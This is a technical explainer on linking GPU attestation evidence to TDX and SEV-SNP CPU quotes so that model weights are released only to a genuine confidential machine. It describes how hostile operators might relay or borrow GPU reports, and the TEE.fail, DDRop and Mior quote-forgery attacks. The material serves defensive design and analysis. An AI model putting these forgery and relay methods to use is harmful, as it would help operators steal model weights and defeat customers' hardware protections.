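The input is 4 × 32 = 128 bytes, and SHA-512 always produces 64 bytes, which exactly fills the field. Hashing R first gives every item a fixed length. Without fixed lengths, an attacker might be able to move bytes from the end of one item to the start of the next without changing the joined string.

The guest asks the CPU for a quote containing this value, then sends the owner the quote, R, the certificates and K. The owner, acting as its own verifier, does the following:

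1. It checks the quote's signature and measurements.
2. It hashes the R and certificates it received, joins them with K and its own record of N, and computes the SHA-512 value again.
3. It compares all 64 bytes with the report data in the quote.
4. It checks R in the usual way, including that the nonce inside is N.

| Input | Forgery it stops |
|---|---|
| Nonce (N) | Replaying an old quote together with its old GPU report |
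| Hash of the GPU report (R) | Removing the GPU report, or replacing it on the way to the owner |
| Hash of the certificates (C) | Presenting the same report with a different certificate chain |
| Guest's public key (K) | Replacing the guest's key with the operator's, so that the owner encrypts a secret to the operator |

For example, the operator might intercept the evidence and swap R for a report from another customer's H100. The operator could have forwarded N to that GPU, so the new report would have a valid signature and the right nonce. But its hash would be different, so the owner's result in step 2 would no longer match the quote. To fix this, the operator would need a new CPU quote, which only software in the guest can request.

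When the check succeeds, the owner knows that software in the measured guest had this exact GPU report and this public key when it requested the quote. The owner also knows that the CPU signed last, because the guest couldn't compute the hash until the GPU report existed. The owner should still require the GPU report to contain N, because otherwise the guest could attach an old report to a new quote.

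The certificate hash adds the least because the report's signature verifies only under the GPU's own key, which already rules out most swaps. The hash would be more useful if the guest took the certificates from the driver's key exchange with the GPU instead of collecting them with the report. The owner could then check whether the GPU that set up the encrypted session also signed the report, but would still rely on the guest to supply the right certificates.

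Both sides also have to encode the inputs identically. Phala, which runs a confidential-computing cloud, puts a SHA-256 hash of a short text statement in the report data. The statement contains the client's nonce and a digest of the service's public keys. Phala tells clients to rebuild the statement with the fields in a fixed order and no whitespace, since one extra space would change the hash and make genuine evidence fail verification.

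Trustee, the open-source verifier and key broker, uses hash binding for guests with several confidential devices. Its client treats one device, normally the CPU, as primary, collects evidence from the others first, and puts a hash of that evidence in the CPU quote. The verifier can then detect whether a GPU report was removed or replaced in transit. NVIDIA uses Trustee as the attestation framework for its confidential containers. The company's reference architecture for proprietary models specifies version 0.4.0 of Trustee's key broker protocol, with a policy that covers both the CPU and the GPU, according to NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*.

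A guest with eight GPUs would have to hash all eight reports in an agreed order. The verifier should also confirm that the reports come from eight different GPUs, since one GPU could sign eight valid reports with the same nonce.

### A GPU nonce made from the guest's key

With hash binding, the CPU quote points to the GPU report, but the GPU report doesn't point back to the guest. The guest can add this second link by deriving the GPU's nonce from its own public key:

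GPU nonce = SHA-256(N ‖ K).

This value, G, is 32 bytes long, so it fits the GPU's nonce field and the GPU needs no new features. The guest requests a report R containing G and then computes

report data = SHA-512(G ‖ SHA-256(R) ‖ C ‖ K).

The owner calculates G from its own nonce and the key it received. It checks that the GPU signed G, then recomputes the report data as before. N no longer appears separately in the second formula, but G depends on it, so an old quote still fails.

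A successful check now proves everything hash binding proves, and also that someone asked the GPU to sign a value made for this guest key. Nobody can reuse the GPU report for a guest with a different key.

Key-derived nonces would help an owner who starts 100 virtual machines and carelessly sends them all the same nonce. With hash binding alone, one GPU report containing that nonce could serve all 100, unless the owner noticed the repeated GPU identity. With key-derived nonces, each virtual machine needs its own GPU report. An owner who already gives each virtual machine a separate nonce gains less.

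### CENSUS's chain through a TLS certificate

CENSUS connected the two kinds of evidence in another way in its April 2025 study on Google Cloud, which used a TDX guest with an H100. The firm could not use Intel's composite method because of compatibility problems, even though Intel had announced general availability for TDX with the H100 seven months earlier. CENSUS therefore wrote its own client and server. The server ran in the guest, and the exchange went as follows:

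1. The client sends the server a nonce.
2. The server generates an Ed25519 key pair and a self-signed certificate that contains the nonce.
3. The server obtains a CPU quote whose report data includes the nonce and a hash of the certificate. It returns the quote and the certificate.
4. The client checks the quote's signature, the measurements, the nonce and the certificate hash.
5. The client opens an HTTPS connection and confirms that the server presents the same certificate.
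6. The server generates a new nonce for the GPU. It confirms that confidential mode is on, that the GPU isn't in development mode and that the GPU is ready for work.
7. The server attests the GPU through NVIDIA's remote service and returns the resulting token.
8. The client validates the token and applies its own policy to the contents.
9. The client uploads its workload over the same connection.

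The client can send the first request unencrypted because it checks everything in the reply against the signed quote. After step 5, the client knows that the connection ends in the attested guest, and therefore that this guest supplied the GPU token and will receive the workload.

The certificate's key links the GPU evidence to the CPU's quote. The CPU never signs anything about the GPU, because the quote already exists when the GPU evidence arrives. The client can therefore request new GPU evidence later without another quote. However, the files don't prove the link to anyone outside the session, and an attacker who stole the server's private key could supply GPU evidence from anywhere.

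In step 6, the server rather than the client chose the GPU's nonce, so the client had to trust the server that the GPU's evidence was fresh. CENSUS could have avoided this by having the server hash the client's nonce together with the certificate and send the result to the GPU. The client had both inputs, so it could have calculated the expected value itself.

The scheme depends heavily on step 4 because the client trusts the server's code from then on. In CENSUS's setup, a script installed the GPU driver and its libraries on the machine's first boot, so a client would also need evidence about that software.

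### Does Intel's composite method work on Google Cloud now?

Neither company has clearly announced that the method works on Google's GPU machines. Intel's release notes through November 2025 list no support for them (Intel, 2025). Intel's June 2026 documentation says the method works on customers' own hardware and with "certain CSPs" (cloud service providers), but doesn't name the providers.

Google's documents don't settle the question either. A Google Cloud announcement lists Intel Trust Authority support for TDX machines in the C3 family, but Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* places the confidential machines with an H100 in a different family, A3. Google's current attestation guide doesn't mention Intel's composite method. A model owner who wants to use the method on A3 machines should test it before building a deployment around it.

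Google issues a single token that covers both the TDX guest and its H100 in Confidential Space, its hardened environment for running containers, as Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* describes. This doesn't suit the owner in the running example, who would be asking the cloud operator to vouch for itself.

### A GPU report nested in a TDX quote

Manifold Labs runs a network called Targon, in which anonymous hardware owners rent out their servers. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, July 2026) describes how the company attests those servers. The system is in production.

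Each guest must attest again about every 72 minutes. A validator, one of several independent parties that check the servers, sends the guest a nonce. Software in the guest attests all its GPUs with NVIDIA's tools. It then combines the result with server metadata, such as the GPU specifications, and embeds the combination in the user data field of a new TDX quote. Patidar and colleagues call this unified attestation and describe the result as "a single cryptographic proof".

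The validator passes everything to Targon's key broker, which sends the quote to Intel Trust Authority. If Intel approves it, the broker checks Intel's signature, compares the measurements with expected values and validates the nested GPU evidence. The server can receive work only if every check passes.

The paper's description can't be literally accurate, because a TDX quote has 64 bytes of report data and GPU evidence is far larger. Most likely, the guest puts a hash of the GPU evidence in the quote and sends the full evidence alongside it, which would make this a form of hash binding. The paper doesn't give the formula or specify whether the validator's nonce reaches the GPU or only the CPU quote. If only the quote contains the nonce, a faulty guest could keep binding the same old GPU report to new quotes.

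Nesting the metadata prevents anyone outside the guest from altering it, but the metadata may still be false, because the guest's software wrote it and the CPU signs whatever that software supplies.

The design also relies on validators to choose the nonces and reject quotes that lack them, even though Patidar and colleagues treat the validators as untrusted. A validator working with a dishonest hardware owner could accept an old quote. Targon reduces this risk by having several validators check each server.

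Targon also ties each guest to the network address from which it first attested, and refuses later requests from any other address. This makes it harder to copy a guest to another site, but the check can't distinguish between two servers behind the same address. Patidar and colleagues leave verification by customers to future work, so for now a model owner on Targon has to rely on the company's broker to check that the CPU and GPU evidence belong together.

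### The combined report in C8s

C8s is a confidential version of Kubernetes from Confidential.ai. The paper *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes the "combined attestation report" that a machine with a confidential GPU produces in two ways. In one passage, the report includes the GPU's evidence, which a central certificate service verifies alongside the CPU's measurement. In another, the CPU's launch measurement itself "additionally attests the GPU hardware and firmware."

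Only the first description fits current hardware, since the launch measurements on TDX and SEV-SNP don't cover a GPU. Asad and colleagues also list what the certificate service checks in a report: the vendor's certificates, the signature, the launch measurement, the firmware version and the nonce. None of these concerns the GPU, so it is hard to tell whether C8s binds the GPU evidence with a hash or just sends it along with the CPU report.

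An attestation service in the guest binds the CPU report to a temporary public key belonging to the workload. If the report passes, the certificate service issues a certificate for that key.

C8s can also run several pods in one guest, and must then identify each one. The attestation service signs a second statement containing the guest's CPU report and the pod's software digest, name and public key. A software signature can cover any amount of data, so the service avoids the 64-byte limit, but the verifier must trust the service's signing key as well as the CPU's.

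Pods in a shared guest can also share its GPU. Evidence from that GPU applies to the whole guest and can't show which pod is using it. By default, C8s gives each pod its own guest, and any GPU the pod uses belongs to that guest alone. An owner who wants GPU evidence about one workload should keep the default.

### A GPU will sign any nonce

All these methods rely on the GPU to sign a value supplied by the requester. The GPU cannot check whether that value is a random number or a hash of a guest's public key. When NVIDIA's verifier reports a nonce match, this shows only that the report contains the value the requester supplied.

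Suppose the operator has replaced the collector in the owner's guest, which has no confidential GPU. The operator also has a second server, in another city, with a genuine H100 in confidential mode. The dishonest collector generates a key pair, derives the GPU nonce G from the key and sends G to the second server. Software there requests a report from the H100 and sends it back. The collector hashes the GPU report into the report data and requests a CPU quote.

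The H100 signed G, G is derived from the guest's key, and the quote contains the hash of the H100's report. Every comparison in the strongest of the four methods therefore succeeds, even though the two chips are in different cities. This is possible because the methods bind messages together, and those messages can be relayed between machines.

However carefully the hashes fit together, the owner's protection against this is still a CPU quote that covers the collector.

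The CPU likewise signs whatever report data it is given, so a quote shows that the 64 bytes came from inside the guest but not which program supplied them. This hardly matters if the guest runs only approved software. But if a customer's container can also request quotes, it could present its own key and a GPU report it found elsewhere. The measured image must therefore restrict the quote interface to the approved collector.

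Even an honest collector hashes whatever report the driver returns. Google describes an official NVIDIA driver as "the root of trust for NVIDIA GPU device attestation", and recommends a boot setting that allows only drivers signed by the operating system's distributor to load.

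## What does a combined attestation result tell the relying party?

A verifier usually checks the CPU quote and the GPU report and issues a signed result, which the model owner uses to decide whether to release the key. The owner may never look at the quote or the report, however the guest links them. The result is easier to act on than the raw evidence, but it can omit important information. For example, it can show that both chips passed without showing that they are used by the same VM.

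The owner could ask for two results, one from each vendor's service. *Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs*, by Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, describes this as the problem facing customers with a TDX guest and an H100. They would have to check signatures under two companies' keys, read two formats and write rules for each. The paper proposes a design, dating from before 2024, in which an application makes one call and gets back one token signed by Intel.

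*Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, gives a more general reason. It proposes that verifiers report a small number of standard conclusions, so that the verifier handles the complexity and a relying party can apply one policy to many kinds of hardware. It also notes that sending raw evidence to the relying party can reveal details that the other side considers private.

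### Intel's composite token

Intel Trust Authority's combined token has a `tdx` section with Intel's findings about the guest and an `nvgpu` section with NRAS's claims about the GPUs. Yeluri and colleagues planned to embed NVIDIA's signed token whole. But in the sample Intel published in June 2026, the GPU section has NVIDIA's claims without its signature, so the owner can check only Intel's signature. An owner who also wants NVIDIA's signature can have the client request a separate GPU token from NRAS.

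One request can cover up to eight GPUs. For each GPU, the token lists the model, the driver and VBIOS versions, a unique device ID and the outcome of each check. The owner can use the IDs to confirm that eight entries describe eight different GPUs. A single true-or-false field summarises the results for all the GPUs. In one of Intel's samples, this field is "false" because the first GPU passes but the second doesn't match its reference values.

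The GPU summary doesn't cover the CPU, and no other field in Intel's sample of a full composite token reports an overall result for the machine. In that sample, the GPU summary is "true" but the CPU's patch status is "OutOfDate". The token lists six Intel security advisories as the reason, and the CPU's patch level dates from May 2025, 13 months before the token.

The example policies in Intel's GPU documentation check only GPU claims. The simplest accepts any token whose GPU summary is "true", so an owner who used it alone would accept a guest with any measurements on a CPU with any patch level. Intel describes most of the examples as fragments to combine into a complete policy.

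The token also has no field showing whether the GPU is attached to the guest. Intel calls the method composite because it uses more than one verifier and its result includes claims about more than one TEE or device. A method can do both without linking the evidence from one TEE or device to the evidence from another.

The owner doesn't necessarily choose the nonce either. In the process Yeluri and colleagues describe, the client gets a nonce from Intel's service and passes it to the GPU. An owner who later receives the token from the guest has to judge its age by Intel's timestamps. The sample token expires five minutes after Intel issues it, which keeps the uncertainty small. Intel advises against using the GPU's nonce in a policy, presumably because people write policies in advance and the nonce is new each time. An owner who did supply the nonce should compare it in their own software.

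### A shared format for TDX guests with NVIDIA GPUs

Kostal and colleagues at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are drafting a fuller format for TDX guests with confidential GPUs on Azure. They want different verifiers to produce the same structure, so that an owner who uses several can write one policy for all of them. Version 02, posted in July 2026, is an individual draft that no IETF working group has adopted.

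Under the draft's "all-or-nothing" rule, the owner should release secrets only when the verifier has established that every component is trustworthy and that all of them are bound together. There is no partial pass for a good CPU with a doubtful GPU. The result describes the machine only as it was when the evidence was collected. The draft also assumes that nobody adds a GPU afterwards and that the GPUs don't share secrets with each other.

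The token has a section for each part of the machine:

- The **CPU section** contains the TDX measurements, the report data, the debug setting and the patch status.
- The **guest section** describes how the virtual machine booted. It draws on a virtual TPM, an emulated security chip that records what the machine loads, and covers settings such as secure boot and kernel debugging.
- Each **GPU section** contains the conclusions of NVIDIA's verifier, including which measurements matched reference values.

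Each GPU section also has a purpose claim. A GPU can produce evidence for the guest or, through a path outside the guest, for the operator's own infrastructure checks. The purpose claim lets the model owner reject a result that came from an infrastructure check. It also distinguishes between ways of using the GPU, with `CC-Bounce-Buffer` as the value in the draft's sample and `CC-TDISP` mentioned as another mode. The claim doesn't identify the guest that is using the GPU.

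The token can also include a public key for delivering secrets. The verifier extracts it from the evidence, and the owner uses it to encrypt the model's decryption key. In the sample, the public key is in the guest section, and its name suggests that it belongs to the virtual TPM. The decryption key therefore goes to the guest, which must then pass the weights to the right GPU.

### What does "provably bound" mean?

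The draft defines an optional claim, `ear_all_submods_bound`, that indicates whether all the parts are "provably bound to each other". The model owner needs this claim most because it addresses whether this guest is using this GPU.

Kostal and colleagues define the combined result in one line and don't specify how a verifier may conclude that it is "true". One verifier might require a hash of the GPU evidence in the CPU quote. Another might accept a matching nonce, and a third might rely on the cloud operator's assurance that it attached the GPU. All three could issue tokens with the same value, although their methods protect against very different attacks. An owner therefore has to find out which test its verifier uses.

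The binding claim is also easy to miss. The draft builds on EAR, a general format for attestation results defined in *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026). Kostal and colleagues list the binding claim among those they reuse from EAR, but the May 2026 version of EAR doesn't contain it. EAR does have an optional map of which components sit beneath which others, but the map describes this arrangement without proving it.

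EAR requires recipients to ignore any claim they don't recognise. A general-purpose EAR program would therefore skip the binding claim, even if its value were "false". The overall status might not show the problem, because the draft bases it on the status of the individual parts. The all-or-nothing rule works only if the owner's policy checks the binding claim by name and treats a missing value as a failure.

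### Reading the sample token

Kostal and colleagues include a sample token in which the overall status is "affirming", the best of four levels. The CPU, guest and GPU statuses are also "affirming", and the binding claim is "true". Software that read only these fields would release the key.

The sample is illustrative and can't be an unedited token from a real machine. The GPU's model field decodes to GH100, the chip in the H100, while its measurements are for a GB100, a Blackwell chip. The token's issue date is in October 2022, three years before it becomes valid. Fossati and colleagues use exactly the same issue time in one of their examples, so somebody probably copied it. The sample still shows how much a good overall status can hide, but it isn't evidence of how Microsoft's or NVIDIA's verifiers behave in practice.

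The CPU's patch status is "OutOfDate", and the token lists two Intel advisories. Alongside the "affirming" status, the token grades different aspects of the CPU with numbers, and the hardware grade is 2. On the scale that Voit and colleagues define, 2 means the hardware and firmware are genuine, while 32 means they are genuine but have known vulnerabilities. A verifier must choose a warning value over an affirming one whenever a warning applies.

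If the advisories describe vulnerabilities that this CPU still has, the grade should be 32. EAR doesn't let a part have a better status than its worst grade, or the whole token a better status than its worst part. The warning would then reach the top:

hardware grade 32 → CPU "warning" → whole token "warning".

The verifier may have had a reason to disregard the advisories, such as a policy that gives operators time to install patches. The token includes the policy's name, `tdx-default-v1`, but not its rules. Voit and colleagues leave it to each verifier to publish what it evaluates.

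The guest section includes the field `tpm_signingdisabled`, which the draft defines as whether the guest has stopped enforcing code signatures and can load unsigned programs. Its value in the sample is "true", which could matter a great deal to the model owner because a modified GPU driver could leak the session keys. However, the field may mean little here, because the sample guest runs Debian Linux and several neighbouring fields describe Windows features. If so, the owner still has to find out whether the Linux kernel rejects unapproved drivers.

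The virtual TPM's evidence covers its registers 0 to 7, which by convention record the firmware, the boot loader and the secure-boot settings. These registers don't normally cover a GPU driver that the guest loads later from disk, so the owner still needs separate evidence for the driver.

NVIDIA's verifier sorts the GPU's measurements into three lists. "Matched" measurements agree with a reference value, "mismatched" ones differ from it, and "unmatched" ones have no reference value. The sample has no mismatches, but the measurements of the GPU's fuses and some of its startup firmware are unmatched.

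An unmatched measurement does not by itself show tampering, because fuses can differ between healthy chips and a single reference value may not suit them all. But fuses also control whether debugging is possible, and firmware is an obvious target for an attacker. The sample gives the GPU's software a grade of 2, meaning the GPU has loaded only recognised, approved code. If the verifier had no reference value for some of the firmware, a grade of 33 seems more accurate, since that is the warning value for unrecognised code.

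The token's top level, guest section and GPU section each contain a different nonce. The top-level nonce can legitimately differ from the others because in EAR it shows that the verifier's response is fresh, while a nonce inside a section comes from the evidence itself. The guest and GPU nonces can also differ if the guest derived one from a key. But the draft doesn't give a formula for this derivation, so the owner can't reconstruct the link that the binding claim marks as "true". The guest's nonce is also just a label with a date and time, which an attacker could guess in advance.

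A careful policy would check at least the following:

| Check | Accept only if |
|---|---|
| Verifier and dates | A verifier the owner trusts signed the token, and its dates are consistent and current |
| Parts present | The token has a CPU section, a guest section and the expected number of GPU sections |
| CPU patch status | It is up to date, or the owner has read and accepted every advisory listed |
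| Guest measurements | They match the owner's own image, including whatever checks the GPU driver |
| GPU measurements | None are mismatched, and the owner has approved any unmatched ones in advance |
| GPU model and purpose | Both are what the owner rented, and the model is the same throughout |
| Nonces | The owner supplied them or can recompute them |
| Binding | The claim is "true", and the verifier has published a test that the owner accepts |
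| Key for secrets | It is the key in the guest's evidence, and the CPU quote covers it |

The last check also shows that the sample's two copies of the key for encrypting secrets, one in the guest's evidence and one extracted by the verifier, end differently. Both are far too short to be complete RSA keys, so they were probably just abbreviated carelessly. In a real token, a difference could mean that the owner was about to encrypt its secret with somebody else's key.

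The policy is stricter than the draft's overall status and will sometimes reject a healthy machine, such as one waiting for a CPU update that the cloud operator may need weeks to install. The owner can allow named exceptions with an end date, which is safer than accepting every token marked "affirming".

### A signed inventory for a whole server

*An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026), also an individual draft, approaches the problem from the operator's side. Its authors, from Microsoft and NVIDIA, posted the first version in September 2026. They point out that anyone checking a whole server today has to query each device separately and then work out from the answers what the server contains, and they propose collecting everything in one signed bundle. Unlike the two tokens above, this bundle is evidence, so a verifier still has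 to judge it.

With the device-assignment token, a lead attester in the guest collects the evidence and signs it. Sun and colleagues split this work between two components. Their lead attester is a trusted part of the server, such as the chip that anchors its secure boot. It measures itself and the server's firmware and signs the bundle's main token. A separate collector finds the devices, gathers their evidence and assembles the bundle. Nobody has to trust the collector, which may drop, reorder or mislabel evidence but can't forge a device's signature.

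The main token doesn't include the devices' evidence. It has a short label for each device, such as `env.gpu.0`, and a hash of that device's evidence:

digest for a device = SHA-384(that device's evidence).

The evidence accompanies the token in its original form, so each device's signature can still be checked. This evidence can be a set of SPDM measurements or a token from the device, including the device-assignment token that Poirier and colleagues propose. Each digest is 48 bytes regardless of the evidence's size, so the lead attester handles little data.

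A verifier goes through six steps:

1. It confirms that the bundle has the right format and uses the required algorithms.
2. It checks the lead attester's certificates and its signature on the main token. The token includes a hash of the signing certificate, so nobody can substitute another certificate for the same key.
3. It compares the nonce with the one it sent, and checks the lead attester's identity and measurements.
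4. It confirms that the token and the attached evidence list exactly the same devices, then recomputes every digest.
5. For each device, it checks the device's own signature and certificates, and confirms that the evidence contains the same nonce.
6. It compares each device's proven identity with the identity it expects for that label.

The first four steps can all succeed with fake GPU evidence. Suppose the operator runs the collector and forges a GPU report. The collector hashes the forged report and gives the digest to the lead attester, which signs it without verifying that a GPU produced the report. The lead attester's signature is valid and the digest matches. Only step 5 exposes the forgery, because the forged report's signature doesn't trace back to NVIDIA.

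A verifier that checked only the devices' signatures could confirm that each piece of evidence was genuine, but it couldn't detect whether anyone had added or removed pieces along the way, and it would have no information about the server's own firmware. The lead attester's signature fixes the set of evidence and ties it to one server's root of trust. If an attacker steals the lead attester's key, that tie is lost, but the attacker still can't forge the devices' signatures.

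The verifier has to check every nonce, because a fresh nonce in the main token shows only that the lead attester signed that token recently. The GPU evidence could be much older. The operator could save a good GPU report, load older firmware with a known flaw, and put a digest of the saved report in a new bundle. Both signatures would be valid, and only the wrong nonce in the GPU evidence would reveal the replay. Sun and colleagues therefore require the verifier to reject any device evidence with a missing, unverifiable or incorrect nonce.

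Even a verifier that performs all six steps needs information from outside the bundle. If the collector leaves a GPU out of both the token and the attached evidence, the two lists still agree. The verifier can detect the omission only with a trusted list of what the server should contain. The verifier also needs to know which GPU belongs under `env.gpu.0`, or the collector could put another genuine GPU's evidence there. In the running example, the list can't come from the operator alone, since the operator could write it to match the substitute.

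The model owner needs attestation from the tenant's side, where the owner's guest runs, and a way to combine the bundle with TDISP. Sun and colleagues' draft excludes both. The lead attester therefore attests to the server, not to a particular confidential VM, and the bundle can't show which guest is using a GPU.

The method in the draft also doesn't prove which physical slot a device is in, or prevent somebody from relaying messages over the bus to a device elsewhere. A verifier that has the expected GPU's identity can detect a different GPU, but it can't detect that the expected GPU is answering through a relay from another server. Sun and colleagues write that deployments needing protection against this must add their own hardware or transport binding.

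## Could evidence from a different GPU be passed off as the attached one?

A relayed GPU report is genuine, so no check on its signature will expose it. The harm depends on what the model owner's secrets reach after the report has passed. There are three cases:

- a substitute GPU, where the operator attaches a genuine confidential GPU other than the one the owner expects
- forwarded traffic, where the host passes everything the guest sends its GPU to a genuine confidential GPU in another server
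- a borrowed report, where a virtual machine that isn't confidential at all presents a report from somebody else's confidential GPU.

Only the borrowed report hands the operator the weights. A substitute GPU or forwarded traffic changes which hardware holds them.

### A substitute GPU

Suppose the owner expects a particular H100, and the operator installs a different one before the guest boots. The driver opens its encrypted session with the new card, and the collector requests a report from it. All the evidence the owner receives is true, and the weights end up in a genuine GPU in confidential mode, where the operator can't read them.

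The operator gains little from passing off another GPU's evidence. It could save money by attaching a cheaper model, but the evidence includes the GPU's architecture, so an owner who checks that field will notice. The more serious risk is that somebody has had time to tamper with a card and extract its attestation key. The operator could then imitate the card in software, and the report would look valid. An owner who worries about this has to specify which individual cards it will accept, rather than accepting any genuine H100.

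### Traffic forwarded to a GPU elsewhere

The hypervisor decides what the guest sees on its PCIe bus. In principle, it could show the guest a virtual card with no local hardware behind it and forward each command and block of ciphertext over a network to a real H100 in another building. The driver and the distant GPU would complete their key exchange as usual, and the host would relay messages it couldn't read.

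An honest, measured guest doesn't prevent this substitution. The collector requests a report through the driver, and the distant GPU signs one containing the owner's nonce. The guest could check that the key that authenticated the session also signed the report. That would catch an operator who combines one GPU's report with another GPU's session, but here the keys match because the distant GPU signed both.

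The weights stay encrypted until they are inside that GPU, but the operator gets to choose where the GPU is. It could be in a laboratory where somebody has unlimited time and good equipment, or in a country the owner wanted to avoid. As *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out, NVIDIA's signed measurements don't "speak to where the machine physically is."

Forwarding would be hard to build. It would also be slow, since a network link usually carries far less data per second than a GPU's PCIe connection. The delay might still be tolerable for a model that fits in GPU memory, because its weights cross the link once and after that the guest mostly sends prompts and receives text.

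An operator could instead move the whole server. CPU evidence doesn't show where the server is either. Flashbots, a research company that uses TEEs for blockchain systems, warns that a server in a garage can produce the same attestation as one run by a large cloud provider.

### A borrowed report

Using a borrowed report is the evidence relay from the start of the running example, but here a program on an ordinary server carries it out. If the owner accepts the report, the decryption key goes to a program whose memory the operator can read.

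The GPU evidence can't reveal this, because NVIDIA's report isn't tied to a particular virtual machine or CPU, and the GPU will sign any nonce. The CPU quote has to stop it, and normally it does:

- An ordinary virtual machine can't produce a CPU quote.
- A genuine confidential VM with a dishonest collector can produce one, but its measurements won't match the owner's image.
- A guest running the owner's image has the right measurements, but its collector requests the report through its own driver and won't accept one from outside.

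An honest, measured guest therefore blocks borrowed reports, as long as nobody can forge the CPU quote that identifies it.

### TEE.fail

Chuang, Seto and colleagues forged such a quote in the TEE.fail attack, disclosed in October 2025. They recovered one of the private keys used in an Intel server's attestation by observing the server's memory traffic.

Intel certifies a key specific to each machine. An Intel program called the Provisioning Certification Enclave uses that key to certify the quoting enclave's key, which signs TDX quotes. The team extracted the machine-specific key from a server with Intel's "UpToDate" status, meaning the server had no missing security patches. They could then certify their own signing keys and sign any quote they liked, on any computer, without a TEE.

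According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum overview of such attacks, the team forged a quote with nonsensical measurements that still verified as UpToDate. An owner who compares measurements would reject that quote, but a forger can just as easily fill in the correct values, which aren't secret if the image has a reproducible build. The forger can also put its own public key, the owner's nonce and a hash of the borrowed GPU report in the report data, so the quote would satisfy even the strongest binding formula.

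The GPU demonstration used dstack, Phala's toolkit for running containers in TDX guests. The team presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two dstack applications, a Jupyter notebook host and a language model interface, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without TEE protection. A model owner who had released a key to such a machine would have given the weights to the machine's operator.

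The team also attacked other systems:

| Target | TEE | What the team obtained |
|---|---|---|
| BuilderNet, which assembles blocks for the Ethereum blockchain | Intel TDX | Configuration secrets, and the ability to trade ahead of users undetected |
| dstack | Intel TDX, with NVIDIA attestation | Valid CPU and GPU attestation for unprotected workloads |
| Secret, a network for private smart contracts | Intel SGX | The network's master key |
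| OpenSSL running in a confidential VM | AMD SEV-SNP on a Zen 5 processor | Signing keys from inside the guest |

The BuilderNet test used a non-production instance, according to the forum overview. The AMD result is also narrower than the Intel ones, because the team stole keys from a program inside a guest but didn't forge AMD's attestation report. Intel (2025) says the research covers its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6.

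The equipment cost less than $1,000. Chuang and colleagues contrast this with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the same kind of attack. According to the forum overview, the attack takes about 15 minutes.

In a security update, Phala acknowledged two separate weaknesses: dstack displayed GPU attestation data without verifying NVIDIA's certificate chain, and the platform didn't enforce a binding between CPU and GPU. Phala rated the problem as low severity. Fixing it would stop an attacker who makes up a GPU report, but it wouldn't have stopped the TEE.fail team, whose GPU report was genuine and who could sign any binding.

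*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a newer, even cheaper attack, in which a device with $159 worth of parts can interfere with confidential VMs on both Intel and AMD servers. On TDX, it lets an attacker start a rogue virtual machine and give it the launch measurement of a legitimate one. The server's own TDX module then attests to the false measurement, so the attacker doesn't have to steal a key. TDX's stronger memory-integrity mode doesn't prevent the forgery.

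### Does it help that physical attacks are out of scope?

Intel and AMD answered TEE.fail by calling such attacks out of scope. Affected servers will probably stay vulnerable, since Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through a microcode update.

The answer is reasonable for an owner who trusts the people with access to the building. Chuang and colleagues object that many customers use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone with a valid attestation join from anywhere, so the attacker may own the building. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement as risks even in a well-run data centre. DDRop needs one brief visit, after which the attacker does everything in software.

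The bigger problem with the vendors' answer is that an attacker can sometimes forge CPU evidence without physically tampering with the hardware. XCA's *Mior* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich, describes a "software-only attack" on AMD SEV-SNP. It requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server, plus a PCIe device such as a graphics card. The operator of a GPU server is likely to have all of these, and the researchers note that AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted.

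Mior interferes with the server's start-up, when AMD's security processor normally sets up a table listing each memory page's owner and the access that owner is allowed. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains that researchers diverted the security processor's writes to a graphics card's memory. Start-up finished without errors, but part of the real table was never set up, so the hypervisor could change protections it should not control.

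The team used this to turn on debugging for a confidential VM that had it disabled, and then read and changed the VM's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. They also used it to copy a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious one, whose attestation reports then described the harmless image.

To pass off a report from a different GPU, the operator only needs to copy a measurement. It could start a guest with a dishonest collector, give the guest the measurement of the owner's image, and relay a report from an H100 elsewhere. This combination is an inference, because the published tests concern the CPU's protections, but each half has worked separately. An operator that can use the debugging route doesn't need a borrowed report, because it can read the weights from the owner's real guest before the driver encrypts them.

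The researchers ran Mior on one processor, an EPYC 9135 from AMD's Zen 5 generation. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be affected but had no such machines with a BIOS they could modify for testing. AMD lists a fix in its SEV firmware dated August 12, 2026, and planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December, so many servers may still lack it.

AMD treats Mior as a flaw to fix, and an owner can enforce the fix by requiring a minimum firmware version in the CPU's report. AMD has published such minimums for Fabricked, the related attack described in *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026). AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists a minimum security version of 0x1C for EPYC 9004 processors and 0x5 for the 9005 series. The Fabricked fix doesn't address Mior, so a 9005 server that meets the Fabricked minimum could still be vulnerable, and the owner has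 to raise the minimum after each new fix.

### Lists of expected chips

Each NVIDIA GPU has its own identity certificate, so the owner can keep a list of acceptable GPUs and reject a report from any other.

A list of permitted cards does less against forwarding and borrowing. The operator can no longer use just any H100, but one listed card can sign reports for any number of unprotected virtual machines, and the operator can also keep that card in an unexpected location. The list must also come from a trustworthy source, because an operator who writes it can include the card in the laboratory.

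If the same GPU appeared in reports from two unrelated guests at once, that would be suspicious, but each customer sees only its own reports. *Proof of Cloud* suggests a public register of virtual TPM keys, partly to detect this kind of duplication. A similar register for GPUs could expose a card the operator had lent to several guests, but it would also reveal a good deal about who was using which hardware.

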